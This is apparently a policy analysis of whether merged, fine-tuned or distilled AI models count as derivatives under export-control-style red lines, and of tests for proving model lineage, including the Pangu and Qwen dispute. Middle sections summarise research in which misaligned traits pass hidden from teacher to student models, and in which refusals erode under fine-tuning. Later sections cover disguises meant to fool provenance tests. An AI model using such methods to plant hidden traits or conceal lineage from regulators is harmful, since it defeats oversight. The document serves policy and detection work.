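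*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged complete chat models with the untuned models they were made from. As the untuned share rose, the merged models became less safe on a test of toxic language. Their scores on a test of hazardous knowledge barely changed, with one model staying between 60% and 62%. This fits Zhou and Rodolà's results. Both parents had the knowledge, but only one had the safety training, so merging diluted that training.

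The paper argues that such merges add no new risk because the untuned model is already public and is the less safe of the two. This argument is reasonable for an open model, but it would not apply if the untuned weights were secret or if the merge combined different dangerous skills from two parent models.

### The case for a rough measure

The share of a prohibited model's content in a derived model can understate or overstate the derived model's danger. Suppose a permitted model becomes prohibited when someone adds a tiny adapter. More than 99% of the prohibited model, measured by weights or training computation, comes from the permitted one. If a second developer adds the same adapter to another copy of the permitted model, the adapter would make up almost none of the result under a content test. Now suppose a hospital takes a prohibited model and trains the dangerous behaviour out of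 it. The hospital's version is harmless but still contains almost all of the original.

Defenders of a content test can reply that it was only meant as a proxy for danger. The de minimis rules do not measure danger either, but companies can calculate the share of controlled content themselves. A regulator with thousands of derived models also needs something easy to check before deciding which ones to test, and developers may have records of how much computation they used and which model they started from.

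This supports using content only to decide which models to test, and even for that purpose the percentage would help little. Nearly every fine-tuned or compressed model would exceed any plausible threshold, so the rule would in effect cover anything built on the original's weights. Only merges would vary widely in their share of original content, and for merges that share has proved a bad guide to behaviour.

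The proxy is easier to defend for some red lines than for others. A few training steps can remove refusals and general good conduct, so the original's content is weak evidence of whether a derived model still has them. Knowledge is more persistent. It remained when researchers removed safeguards or merged chat models with their untuned versions, and it often came back after unlearning. Content is therefore a better reason to suspect a derived model when the red line concerns knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon, even if the model refuses to help when regulators first test it.

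## Does distillation make a student the direct product of its teacher?

A developer can distil a teacher model without a copy of its weights, by training a student model on the teacher's answers or the probabilities behind them. The student contains none of the teacher's weights, so a derived-item rule can cover it only if the rule is based on how the developer made the student.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

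A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), trained students to match a teacher's probabilities. If z<sub>i</sub> is the score of token i, its probability is:

p<sub>i</sub> = exp(z<sub>i</sub> / T) ÷ Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(z<sub>j</sub> / T)

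T is called the temperature. At T = 1 the formula gives the model's ordinary probabilities. A higher temperature evens them out, so the student learns more about the options the teacher thought unlikely. Training then tries to reduce the following loss, where p is the teacher's probability and q the student's, both at the same temperature:

L = T² × Σ<sub>i</sub> p<sub>i</sub> × ln(p<sub>i</sub> / q<sub>i</sub>)

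The loss is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. The T² factor keeps the training adjustments roughly the same size when the temperature changes.

Suppose both models have to complete the sentence "The capital of Australia is", and only three words are possible.

| Next word | Teacher's score | Teacher, T = 1 | Teacher, T = 2 | Student's score | Student, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
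| Canberra | 4 | 87% | 67% | 2 | 42% |
| Sydney | 2 | 12% | 24% | 2 | 42% |
| Melbourne | 0 | 2% | 9% | 0 | 16% |

At T = 2 the sum is 0.12, and multiplying by 4 gives a loss of 0.48. Training raises the student's score for Canberra and lowers the other two. The student learns the right answer and that Sydney is a more likely mistake than Melbourne.

In a newer variant, the student generates the text and is trained to match the teacher's probabilities at every position, so it is not trained on any text the teacher wrote. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used this method, with a loss that weights the comparison by the student's probabilities instead of the teacher's.

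### Learning from text alone

Matching the teacher's probabilities usually requires its weights or its owner's cooperation, because customers of a paid service mostly get only text. In the example, they would see the word "Canberra" without the 87%, and the loss would simplify to −ln(q), where q is the student's probability for that word at T = 1. Here q is 47%, so the loss is 0.76. Customers would learn nothing about the teacher's second choice from one answer, but they would gradually learn about it from thousands of answers to similar questions.

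A teacher's text is often enough to train a capable student, especially when the teacher writes out its reasoning. In its January 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek described fine-tuning smaller models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. One of these models, built on Alibaba's Qwen with 32 billion weights, solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition for school students, compared with 79.8% for R1. The same Qwen model reached only 47.0% when DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning without a teacher.

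Distillation can also work with far fewer examples. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models. The Qwen model had solved 8 of the same competition's 30 problems before fine-tuning, and it solved 15 afterward. They suggest that the student had already acquired the ability in pre-training and that the examples only activated it. If so, part of what looks like the teacher's contribution came from the student's own pre-training.

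Refusals transfer less reliably because their transfer depends on what the developer collects. Someone who wants a teacher's skill at mathematics and coding has no reason to collect its refusals to discuss nerve agents. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that students distilled from R1 performed worse on safety tests than the safety-trained models they were built on. The damage came from fine-tuning on the teacher's reasoning, much as ordinary fine-tuning can erode refusals. A developer can also collect evasions on purpose. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, DeepSeek had Anthropic's model Claude write "censorship-safe alternatives" to politically sensitive questions.

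A student can therefore have much of its teacher's ability but few of the teacher's safeguards. This is a good reason to look at students when applying a red line on knowledge or skill, even if their developers did nothing improper.

### Hidden traits and the shared base model

Some traits pass from teacher to student through text unrelated to those traits. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this effect, which they call subliminal learning, in 2025 and published the work in *Nature* in 2026.

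In the main experiment, the researchers tell the teacher that it loves owls in its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. They then ask it to continue lists of random numbers and discard any reply that contains anything except numbers. They fine-tune a copy of the same model on the remaining lists, without the owl prompt, and ask it for its favourite animal. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, the share of answers naming owls rose from about 12% to about 60%.

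The effect extends beyond harmless preferences to misalignment. In another experiment, the teacher was a model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. The researchers collected its worked solutions to school mathematics problems and removed wrong or suspicious ones. Students trained on the rest gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of unrelated questions, compared with less than 1% for students of ordinary teachers.

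Cloud and colleagues found that this worked when teacher and student came from the same base model and mostly failed when they did not. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarises their mathematical argument that, if the two share a base model, a single, sufficiently small training step on text the teacher wrote, whatever its subject, moves the student's weights towards the teacher's.

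Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer a mechanism in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that a prompt about loving cats acts much like a steering vector, a fixed pattern added to the model's internal activity, and that the student learns a similar pattern from the teacher's number lists. When they removed the pattern from the teacher while it generated the lists, nearly all of the effect disappeared. A different model represents "cat" with a different pattern, which would explain why the base model matters. Patterns taken from one model, OLMo, made number lists written by another, Qwen, harder to predict, when a shared pattern should have made them easier to predict.

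Two later studies disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained students on 10,000 number lists and asked each of 50 questions 100 times. An untrained Qwen model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training with a medium-sized adapter, this rose to 50.4%, but only if the test used the same system prompt as the training; with no system prompt, it was 12.9%. The effect also disappeared under full fine-tuning, so they call it fragile and a by-product of low-rank adaptation.

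Tang and colleagues did get transfer under full fine-tuning, and they found much weaker transfer between models that share no base. They ran thousands of trials with small models and counted the trials in which the student favoured the teacher's animal more than any student of an ordinary teacher did. The last column gives the typical effect size in those trials.

| Teacher and student | Trials in which the student beat every control | Median increase in preference |
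|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different designs | 14% | 2.5 points |

These students learned from number lists. When students instead learned to match the teacher's probabilities, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. In 13 of the 30, the unrelated teacher passed on more than a teacher built from the student's own base. Some of that signal was barely hidden, because the teacher's probabilities include those for animal names. Excluding those names in a related test cut the transfer sharply. Most of the detailed experiments used models with 160 million weights and measured preferences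 for animals, trees and colours, so the exact figures are weak evidence about frontier models.

Other work also suggests that the need for a shared base is a matter of degree. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that transfer between different models can occur when the teacher is asked about a broad range of subjects. Filtering is a weak defence. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites experiments in which traits survived faithful paraphrasing of the teacher's text. Masking, which hides certain words from the student during training, works better. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a study that traced most of the effect to the rare positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens, and largely removed it by masking those positions.

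The risk of passing on hidden traits is greatest when a company distils one of its own models into another version of the same model. An outsider who trains an unrelated model on purchased text gets mainly what the text contains. Egan and colleagues were also able to remove an inherited animal preference from a student with almost no effect on its performance at other tasks. A student can keep its teacher's skills and lose its character, or the reverse, so distillation doesn't guarantee that the student will have either.

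### Is the student a direct product?

A content test finds nothing in the student that came from the teacher. If both started from the same open model, the test would detect that model but none of the changes that produced the teacher.

Under current US law, the direct product rule doesn't cover a student model on account of its teacher. Each version of the rule starts from technology or software on the control list, which has had no entry for model weights since November 2026. The argument below is therefore about how similar wording would work in an agreement on red lines.

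The case for calling the student a direct product rests on the word "use". The developer runs the teacher, which is at least partly software, to make the student. In DeepSeek's experiment, using a teacher added more than 25 percentage points over training without one. BIS regards a disk drive as covered because its factory inspected the surfaces with a particular kind of laser equipment, and a teacher contributes far more to a student than that. The comparison is closest when the teacher grades the student's work during training, much as testing equipment checks goods on a production line. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek used Claude in roughly this way, to score answers against a marking scheme.

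A student is hard to classify as its teacher's direct product because a direct product has to be the immediate product of the technology. The immediate product of running a teacher is an answer. The student comes later, after its developer has collected the answers, discarded the bad ones and used the rest to train a model that may already have cost millions of dollars to pre-train. Similarly, the immediate product of chip-design software is a design, not the finished chip.

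A lawyer could try to join the two steps by arguing that the answers are specified technology, but most answers are nothing like listed technology. Several versions of the rule can start from foreign technology that is itself a direct product, so the student might be a direct product of any answers that did qualify.

On the ordinary meaning of the words, a student trained on purchased text is probably not a direct product. The case is stronger for one trained against its teacher's live probabilities. A treaty that depended on this distinction would be easy to exploit, since both methods can transfer the same dangerous skill. The treaty would do better to name training on a model's outputs explicitly, as BIS did in 2025 when it decided whose computation to count. The 10% condition in that rule would need to change, because Muennighoff and colleagues' 1,000 examples were a tiny fraction of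 their student's total training.

### Is it technology "drawn from" the teacher?

The EAR's rule on foreign technology made by consulting American technology fits distillation better, because it requires neither copying nor an immediate product. Subliminal learning gives this argument some support, because a student that shares its teacher's base model can acquire something specific to the teacher's weights that no reader could find in the training text.

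However, it is unclear whether the student's developer consulted the teacher's weights or only its answers. Suppose an American engineer answers a foreign company's questions by telephone. BIS would ask what information the engineer disclosed, and would not treat everything the engineer knows as exported. By the same reasoning, the developer consulted only the teacher's answers, since it never received the weights.

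The rule also applies only to controlled technology, and unlisted weights count as controlled for only a few destinations, such as Cuba. Even for those destinations, someone would have to estimate what share of the student's value came from the teacher. For the Qwen student, one could argue for almost any figure, depending on how much of the value one attributed to the original pre-training.

### Remote use and the status of an answer

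BIS has long held that using a computer in another country is different from receiving an export. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS issued an advisory opinion in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud is not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed this in 2014. BIS similarly held that a company could let foreigners remotely use commercial or dual-use software on American servers without exporting it, as long as they could not download it and did not receive code, a licence key or controlled technology.

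A developer in Beijing who sends questions to Claude therefore does not receive an export of Claude. When BIS formed this view, hosted software typically produced a calculation or a processed document, and nobody could rebuild the software from that output. But a developer with enough output from a language model can use it to train a partial substitute. The November 2026 rule narrows BIS's position on remote access, but it controls chips for large data centres, not a chatbot's replies.

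The proviso about controlled technology matters because a model's answer can itself be an export. Detailed instructions for making a controlled chemical pump could be controlled technology, whether a person or a model wrote them. A proof in number theory or a birthday poem is not technology, so the Bureau of Industry and Security has no jurisdiction over it. Computer code is software, though most of it would not be on the control list.

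Even unlisted technology needs a licence if it goes to a company on the Entity List. The Chinese developer Z.AI (Zhipu) has been on that list since January 2025. If an American company knowingly sent Z.AI answers that amounted to technology, it would arguably need a licence, whether or not Z.AI used them for distillation. The exclusion for published information might not cover these answers, because American developers that block access from China are not offering their answers to everyone. But the licence requirement would apply to each answer, and would do little to settle the status of a student trained on a million of them.

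### What American developers allege

The dispute over distillation has so far been about how Chinese companies got the teacher models' answers. On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent American lawmakers a memo accusing DeepSeek of using distillation to "free-ride" on the abilities of models from OpenAI and other leading laboratories, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Just Security reports that the memo went to the House Select Committee on China and accused DeepSeek employees of writing code to get access to American models. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reports that Google complained the same month of a campaign that sent Gemini more than 100,000 requests.

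In the most detailed allegation, made on 23 February, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Just Security describes one network of intermediaries that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with unrelated traffic. When Anthropic banned accounts, replacements appeared within hours.

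These figures come from companies that compete with the accused and want government protection. Anthropic says it identified the accused companies with high confidence, partly from internet addresses and request metadata. The figures count requests, which indicate little about what a student model learned. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were about 1% of the total, but 150 times the number of examples in Muennighoff and colleagues' experiment.

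China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American accusations on 9 September. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the ministry said the accusations lacked factual and legal grounds and called distillation a widely used, neutral technique. That description of distillation is hard to dispute, and Anthropic itself calls the technique legitimate in general. Writers, artists and news organisations are also suing American developers, whom they accuse of training on their work without permission, which weakens any claim that learning from someone else's output is theft in itself.

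Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, accepts much of this and argues that the United States should punish industrial-scale fraud without restricting distillation itself. He thinks a ban on distillation would be unenforceable because any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data. He also thinks distillation explains less of China's progress than many in Washington believe, and credits R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning.

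### What Washington did in 2026

In April, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in a memo that coordinated campaigns "systematically extract capabilities from American AI models", according to ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems*. In July, after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese laboratories that had built their models on "theft". Kratsios said the next day that Moonshot had built a platform to copy Anthropic's Fable model while evading detection. In September, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint warning, advising developers to share intelligence and to alter a model's responses when they suspect malicious distillation.

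The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill in Congress, would use export controls and sanctions against foreign companies that extract models' abilities without authorisation. Reports differ on how far it got. On 10 July, the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 reported in *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026) that the House had passed it. A Taiwanese news report from 29 July, 何's *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (2026), mentions only that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unopposed. In mid-November, Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) was still urging the federal government to pass the bill and put the companies involved on the Entity List.

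Critics of the bill object that it relies too heavily on breaches of a company's terms of service. Those terms are private contracts that differ between companies, and the companies can change them at any time. According to the Taiwanese report, the critics want a narrower definition that combines deliberate account fraud with systematic extraction, and they want the government to publish a summary of its evidence against each company it names.

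A more modest bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, followed in October. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the act would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The institute would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that open models depend on.

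BIS tightened control of computing power in November but made no rule that treats a distilled model as a controlled item. None of the other measures would do that either. They penalise a company for how it obtained the teacher's answers, but anyone can still download the student. An agreement on red lines would need to control mainly the student itself, however it was trained, because a student that a licensed customer trained openly could be just as dangerous as one trained through fake accounts.

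Private defences may have had more effect than the law. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times, says Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. One person familiar with the matter said increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly responsible, and that the new restrictions on computing power could push the release into 2027. Z.AI did not immediately comment.

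This is a single anonymous account of a delay that had more than one cause, but it fits Fedasiuk's expectation that blocking distillation would slow Chinese developers without stopping them. In the same week, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model a quarter of the size planned for GLM-5.5. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, writes that Moonshot made this switch after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out. Safeguards at two companies offer little protection if developers can distill the same capabilities from a third company's model.

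### How private licences define a derivative

Some developers had already written rules on whether a student model counts as a derivative while governments were arguing about fraud. The table compares three of them.

| Licence | Operative words | Consequence for a student |
|---|---|---|
| Google's terms for the first three generations of Gemma | "transfer of patterns of the weights, parameters, operations, or Output of Gemma" | It is a "Model Derivative", and Google's restrictions on use follow it |
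| Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 | Using outputs to "create, train, fine tune, or otherwise improve an AI model" | If the developer distributes it, its name must begin with "Llama" |
| DeepSeek's licence for R1 | Permits "distillation for training other LLMs" | No special restrictions |

Gemma's terms come closest to a lineage test for students. They expressly count models trained on synthetic data from Gemma as derivatives, and they require anyone who distributes a derivative to impose the same restrictions on its users. Unlike the direct product rule, however, they cover a new model only if the training was meant to make it "perform similarly to Gemma", so a developer who used Gemma to tidy up some training data would probably not have made a derivative. Gemma's outputs are expressly not derivatives.

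A red line could borrow this structure, but it would be safer to ask whether the student "performs similarly in the prohibited respect" than whether the developer intended it to. A test of purpose works in a contract between businesses, but it would miss a developer who passes on a dangerous ability without meaning to.

Meta's licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 prohibited customers from using the models' outputs to improve other large language models. From Llama 3.1, Meta allowed this but required the resulting model's name to include "Llama". Tracing a model this way takes little effort because the developer must declare its ancestor publicly, but a dishonest developer can leave the name out.

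All of these are contracts, so they bind only the people who accept them. Someone who finds a collection of Gemma's answers online and trains a model on it may never have agreed to Google's terms, and Google would then need another legal claim. A treaty could cover that person through national laws that apply to everyone. It would also have to override the owner's permission. DeepSeek is entitled to let anyone distil R1, but if R1 had an ability that a red line prohibited, that permission could not exempt a student model that had learned it.

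## Can anyone prove that one model descends from another?

A lineage test needs evidence of ancestry, and a developer who has built on a prohibited model has good reason to hide that evidence. Export officials have a similar problem because a finished chip has no record of the machines that made it. They mostly do without laboratory proof and instead require companies to ask questions and keep records of the answers.

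### Paperwork instead of proof

An exporter that relies on the de minimis threshold has to do the calculation itself and keep a record of its method. Asking the Bureau of Industry and Security to classify the product is no substitute, because the Export Administration Regulations state that a classification does not determine whether an item is subject to them.

BIS offers companies a template certificate for the direct product rule, the *Model Certification for Purposes of the FDP Rule* (Supplement No. 1 to part 734). An authorised official of the supplier names the item and the customer, and lists the versions of the rule that would cover the item if it went to certain destinations or buyers. Without describing its machines, a Taiwanese chip factory could warn a server manufacturer that the factory's processors would be subject to the EAR if they went to Russia. Any company in the supply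 chain can give or request a certificate, and several can sign the same one.

The certificate is optional, and the official vouches for it only to the best of their "knowledge". A company that relies on one must keep it on file and still exercise due diligence. The template can also be out of date. In August 2026 it still omitted the two versions of the rule for chipmaking equipment that BIS had added in December 2024.

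A supplier's certificate does not protect a buyer who has reason to doubt it. The buyer must still resolve any red flags, and can no longer plead ignorance once BIS has notified it that an item is covered. Misjudging how a product was made cost Seagate hundreds of millions of dollars.

AI developers could sign similar certificates stating which model they started from and whose outputs they trained on. This would probably work for companies with customers and reputations to lose. It would do little about someone who uploads a merged model under a pseudonym, and even an honest developer may not know where a purchased dataset came from. In those cases, a regulator would need evidence from the model itself.

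### What the weights reveal

Researchers have developed several kinds of test, which differ mainly in what the tester needs.

| Test | From the suspect model | From the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Independence of weights | Weights | Weights |
| Similarity of internal activity | Weights | Weights |
| Training order | Answers, preferably with probabilities | Order of the training examples |
| Planted fingerprint | Answers | A secret that the developer planted before release |
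| Inherited watermark | Text | A watermark in the original's outputs, and its key |

Descent is easiest to prove for a fine-tuned model whose weights are available. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that relies on training starting from random weights. Each layer of a model contains thousands of units, and their order depends on that random start. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the same layer of the other. If the models are unrelated, the pairing is random, but if one is a fine-tuned version of the other, most units pair with the unit in the same position.

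The tester then calculates a p-value, the probability that unrelated models would match at least this well by chance, and combines the results from all the layers. Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 models of the same design, which form 210 pairs. The test identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the software to store (below about 10<sup>-307</sup>). One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train its ancestor, Llama 2.

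Exact p-values let a regulator choose the false-positive rate, the share of unrelated pairs that the test wrongly flags. With a cut-off of one in ten billion, the test would still have flagged all 69 related pairs. However, the calculation accounts only for chance matches, not for a mislabelled file, and it assumes that nobody has disguised the model after training.

Zhu and colleagues built a second test for disguised models and models of different designs. It has no mathematical guarantee, but its results on 141 unrelated pairs looked like chance. Its results on related pairs stayed near zero, even after the researchers had retrained individual layers from scratch. The test can also locate shared parts. For example, it identified which layers Meta had used from Llama 3.1-8B to make two smaller models.

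Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, compare the tables of numbers that represent each model's vocabulary. On a public benchmark, their method separated related from unrelated models perfectly. They also tested two ways to disguise a relationship between models. The first ruined the model's performance before it hid the relationship, and the second stopped working after the model was trained a little further. They acknowledge that some other disguises might escape their method.

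These traces last because they date from before training. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) found that a signature from a model's random starting weights was still detectable at every later stage of training. Models with different starting weights did not acquire the same signature, even when they trained on the same data in the same order. Two models built from the same starting weights therefore count as related even if neither was made from the other.

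Comparing internal activity is less reliable. The tester gives both models the same text and measures how similar their internal responses are. At a 1% false-positive rate, one such method found only 63.4% of related models on the benchmark that Zhang and Goldstein used. *FNF* (2026) reports that the standard measure of this similarity was consistently high even for clearly unrelated models. Models that learn from similar text may process it in similar ways even if neither was built from the other.

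### Parents, children and siblings

Even a perfect test of relatedness would not prove descent. Suppose the prohibited model is a fine-tuned version of a Llama model. The test would flag that Llama model and every other fine-tuned version of it, though none of them descends from the prohibited model.

*Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell which of two related models came first by using a third model from the same family. Separate fine-tuning runs usually move a model's weights in unrelated directions, roughly at right angles to each other. A parent and two of its children therefore form a triangle with the right angle at the parent. If both children have moved the same distance, the angle at each child is 45 degrees. The method measures the cosine of the angle at each of the two models being compared, which in this example is 0 for the parent and about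 0.71 for the child, and picks the model with the lower value as the parent.

In tests on 176 language models from 16 families, this method identified the parent in 95.3% of cases. Telling parent-child pairs from siblings was harder, with an average accuracy of 82.4% across the two types. The researchers relied on uploaders' declarations for the true family relationships, so some apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels. An error rate near one in five would be too high for a finding of guilt, especially since siblings of a prohibited model could greatly outnumber its children.

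Merging makes descent harder to prove. Where a merge copies whole layers, the localised test can find them, as Zhu and colleagues did with a model that contains parts of Mistral-7B. But if someone averages several fine-tuned versions of one base model, finding the base does not show which versions were used. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a more modest result, a list of candidate sources with a fixed limit on the chance of leaving out a true one, and notes that several sources can be statistically indistinguishable. Such a list could give a regulator reason to investigate, but it would not prove that the prohibited model was a source.

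### When only the answers are available

A company that offers its model over the internet can keep the weights secret. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that doesn't need them. Language models tend to memorize recent training examples better than earlier ones, so the original's developer checks whether the suspect model assigns higher probability to examples that came later in the original's training. Because the developer had shuffled the examples, an unrelated model should show no such pattern.

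The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of two families of open models. All but six had p-values of about one in a hundred million or lower. The pattern is faint, so the tester may need to submit millions of tokens. The test is easiest when the interface reveals probabilities, but the researchers could also estimate these from ordinary answers. The three models with the weakest results had become much worse at predicting the original's training text, which suggests that they went undetected partly because their quality had dropped.

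The evidence is much weaker if the tester cannot query the model and has only text it has already produced. One version of the test needed several hundred thousand tokens. Another needed only a few hundred, but the tester had to retrain copies of the original model, and the test could no longer detect descent once someone had fine-tuned the suspected model on about 1% as much data as the original was trained on.

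Other tests compare two models' answers to the same questions, without using the weights. Li and colleagues tried an existing test of this kind on 160 derived models. It linked 146 of them to the right base model and gave one false alarm in 2,400 pairings with the wrong base. However, Kuditipudi and colleagues found that separately trained models with similar training data can behave more alike than an original and its real descendant, so the false-alarm rate could be higher among close competitors.

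*Stemma* (2026), another test that needs only text from the suspect model, assumes that nobody has adapted the model or its interface to evade the test. This may be reasonable in a licensing dispute with a careless company, but a developer hiding a prohibited model would have a strong reason to make such changes.

Before releasing a model, a developer can plant a fingerprint by training it to give a secret reply to a secret question. The developer can later put that question to suspect models. *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (2024) reports that one or two tries were enough to get the reply under a range of standing instructions. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports a 99% success rate on a model with 500 million weights. These figures measure how reliably a marked model responds, and are weaker evidence that the mark would survive someone trying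 to remove it. The method also doesn't work for models whose developers planted no fingerprint before publishing the weights, and demonstrating a match in public reveals the secret.

### Watermarks that pass to a student

Distillation is the hardest case. Zhu and colleagues deliberately count a student model as independent of its teacher, because the student's weights are randomly initialized separately. Even a perfect test of weights would therefore classify a distilled student as independent.

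A watermark in the teacher's answers could leave a trace. In a common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half at each step, and the teacher slightly favours green tokens. A student trained on enough of this text may learn the same preference. If g is the number of green tokens in a sample of n tokens, the detector calculates:

z = (g − n/2) ÷ √(n/4)

The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the green count exceeds what chance would produce. If 60% of the teacher's tokens are green, z is 6.3 for 1,000 tokens, which is overwhelming evidence. If the student inherits the watermark only weakly and 53% of its tokens are green, z is just 1.9 for 1,000 tokens but rises to 6 for 10,000. A tester who can keep querying the student can therefore detect a faint inherited watermark.

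*Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers* (2026) tested watermark-based fingerprints in a Llama model with 3 billion weights. Its scores measure the strength of a watermark's signal, not how often the test would wrongly flag an unrelated model. The strongest watermark scored about 65 before modification, 66 after rounding to 4 bits and 29 after one form of pruning. Several subtler watermarks started between 9 and 14. Kuditipudi and colleagues cite evidence that later fine-tuning often destroys a watermark.

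A positive watermark test would not prove that a developer queried the teacher model, because text from popular chatbots is all over the internet and the developer could have trained on watermarked text found there. If the teacher had no watermark, the best evidence may come from account records rather than the student model. American companies have based their accusations of distillation on such records.

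### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

The best-known public dispute over a model's ancestry concerns Pangu Pro MoE, which Huawei released on 30 June 2025. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its many sub-networks for each token. Four days after the release, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper claiming that Huawei had built the model by upcycling Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, that is, by copying its weights into a mixture-of-experts design and continuing training.

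In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) looked at four weight matrices in each layer that control how the model relates words to one another. They calculated the standard deviation of each matrix, a measure of how widely its weights are spread, and plotted the values from the first layer to the last. They then put the curves on a common scale and measured the correlation between different models' curves, where 1 means that two curves have the same shape.

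The correlations between Pangu and Qwen for the four types of matrix were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, averaging 0.927. Most pairs among the 12 models compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The method also detected several known relationships, including the one between an earlier Qwen model and the smaller model that Alibaba had upcycled to make it.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim on 5 July. According to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025), the lab said Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and called it the first large-scale model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips.

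Critics had also found an Alibaba copyright notice for Qwen in Huawei's published code, as zhangxinyue (2025) reported for TMTPost. Huawei replied that it had used other open-source code in line with the relevant standards, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. The notice is good evidence that Huawei reused code, but not that it reused weights, since a developer can run borrowed code with weights trained from scratch. ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025) notes a former employee's claim that Pangu reused elements of Qwen.

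HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, according to The Decoder. The author's anonymity matters less than it would for testimony, because Huawei and Alibaba have both published the weights and others can repeat the calculation. A more serious weakness is that a dozen models are too few to establish an error rate. Yoon and colleagues accept that the curves reflect a model's architecture as well as its training history, so part of the match might come from similar design choices. They also accuse Huawei of fabricating its technical report, which a correlation cannot show.

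Later assessments of the method are fairly favourable. On the benchmark that Zhang and Goldstein used, it found 99.2% of related models at a 1% false-positive rate, but they listed Pangu as a model of "unclear origin". In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) tested the method on more than 110 pairs. It gave high scores to models that share a base but was poor at distinguishing unrelated models from different-sized models in the same series. They rescaled the scores, so their results do not directly show how unusual a score of 0.927 is.

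The public evidence for a connection is therefore serious but inconclusive. An inspector with access to the copies of Pangu that Huawei saved during training could answer the question by testing their weights. If Huawei trained Pangu from scratch, the earliest copies should show no trace of Qwen, whereas an upcycled model would have resembled Qwen most closely at the start.

### Screening thousands of models

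A test can have a low false-positive rate and still flag mostly innocent models. Suppose a regulator screens 10,000 models, of which 50 descend from a prohibited one and 9,950 do not. The share of flagged models that really are descendants is:

Share correct = (50 × detection rate) ÷ (50 × detection rate + 9,950 × false-positive rate)

With a 1% false-positive rate, the regulator wrongly flags about 100 models. Even if the test catches all 50 descendants, they make up only a third of the roughly 150 flagged models. The table applies the formula to three of the published results.

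| Test | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Descendants flagged | Innocent models flagged | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal activity | 63.4% | 1% | 32 | 100 | 24% |
| Spread of weights, as used on Pangu | 99.2% | 1% | 50 | 100 | 33% |
| Answers only, as tested by Li and colleagues | 91.3% | 0.04% | 46 | 4 | 92% |

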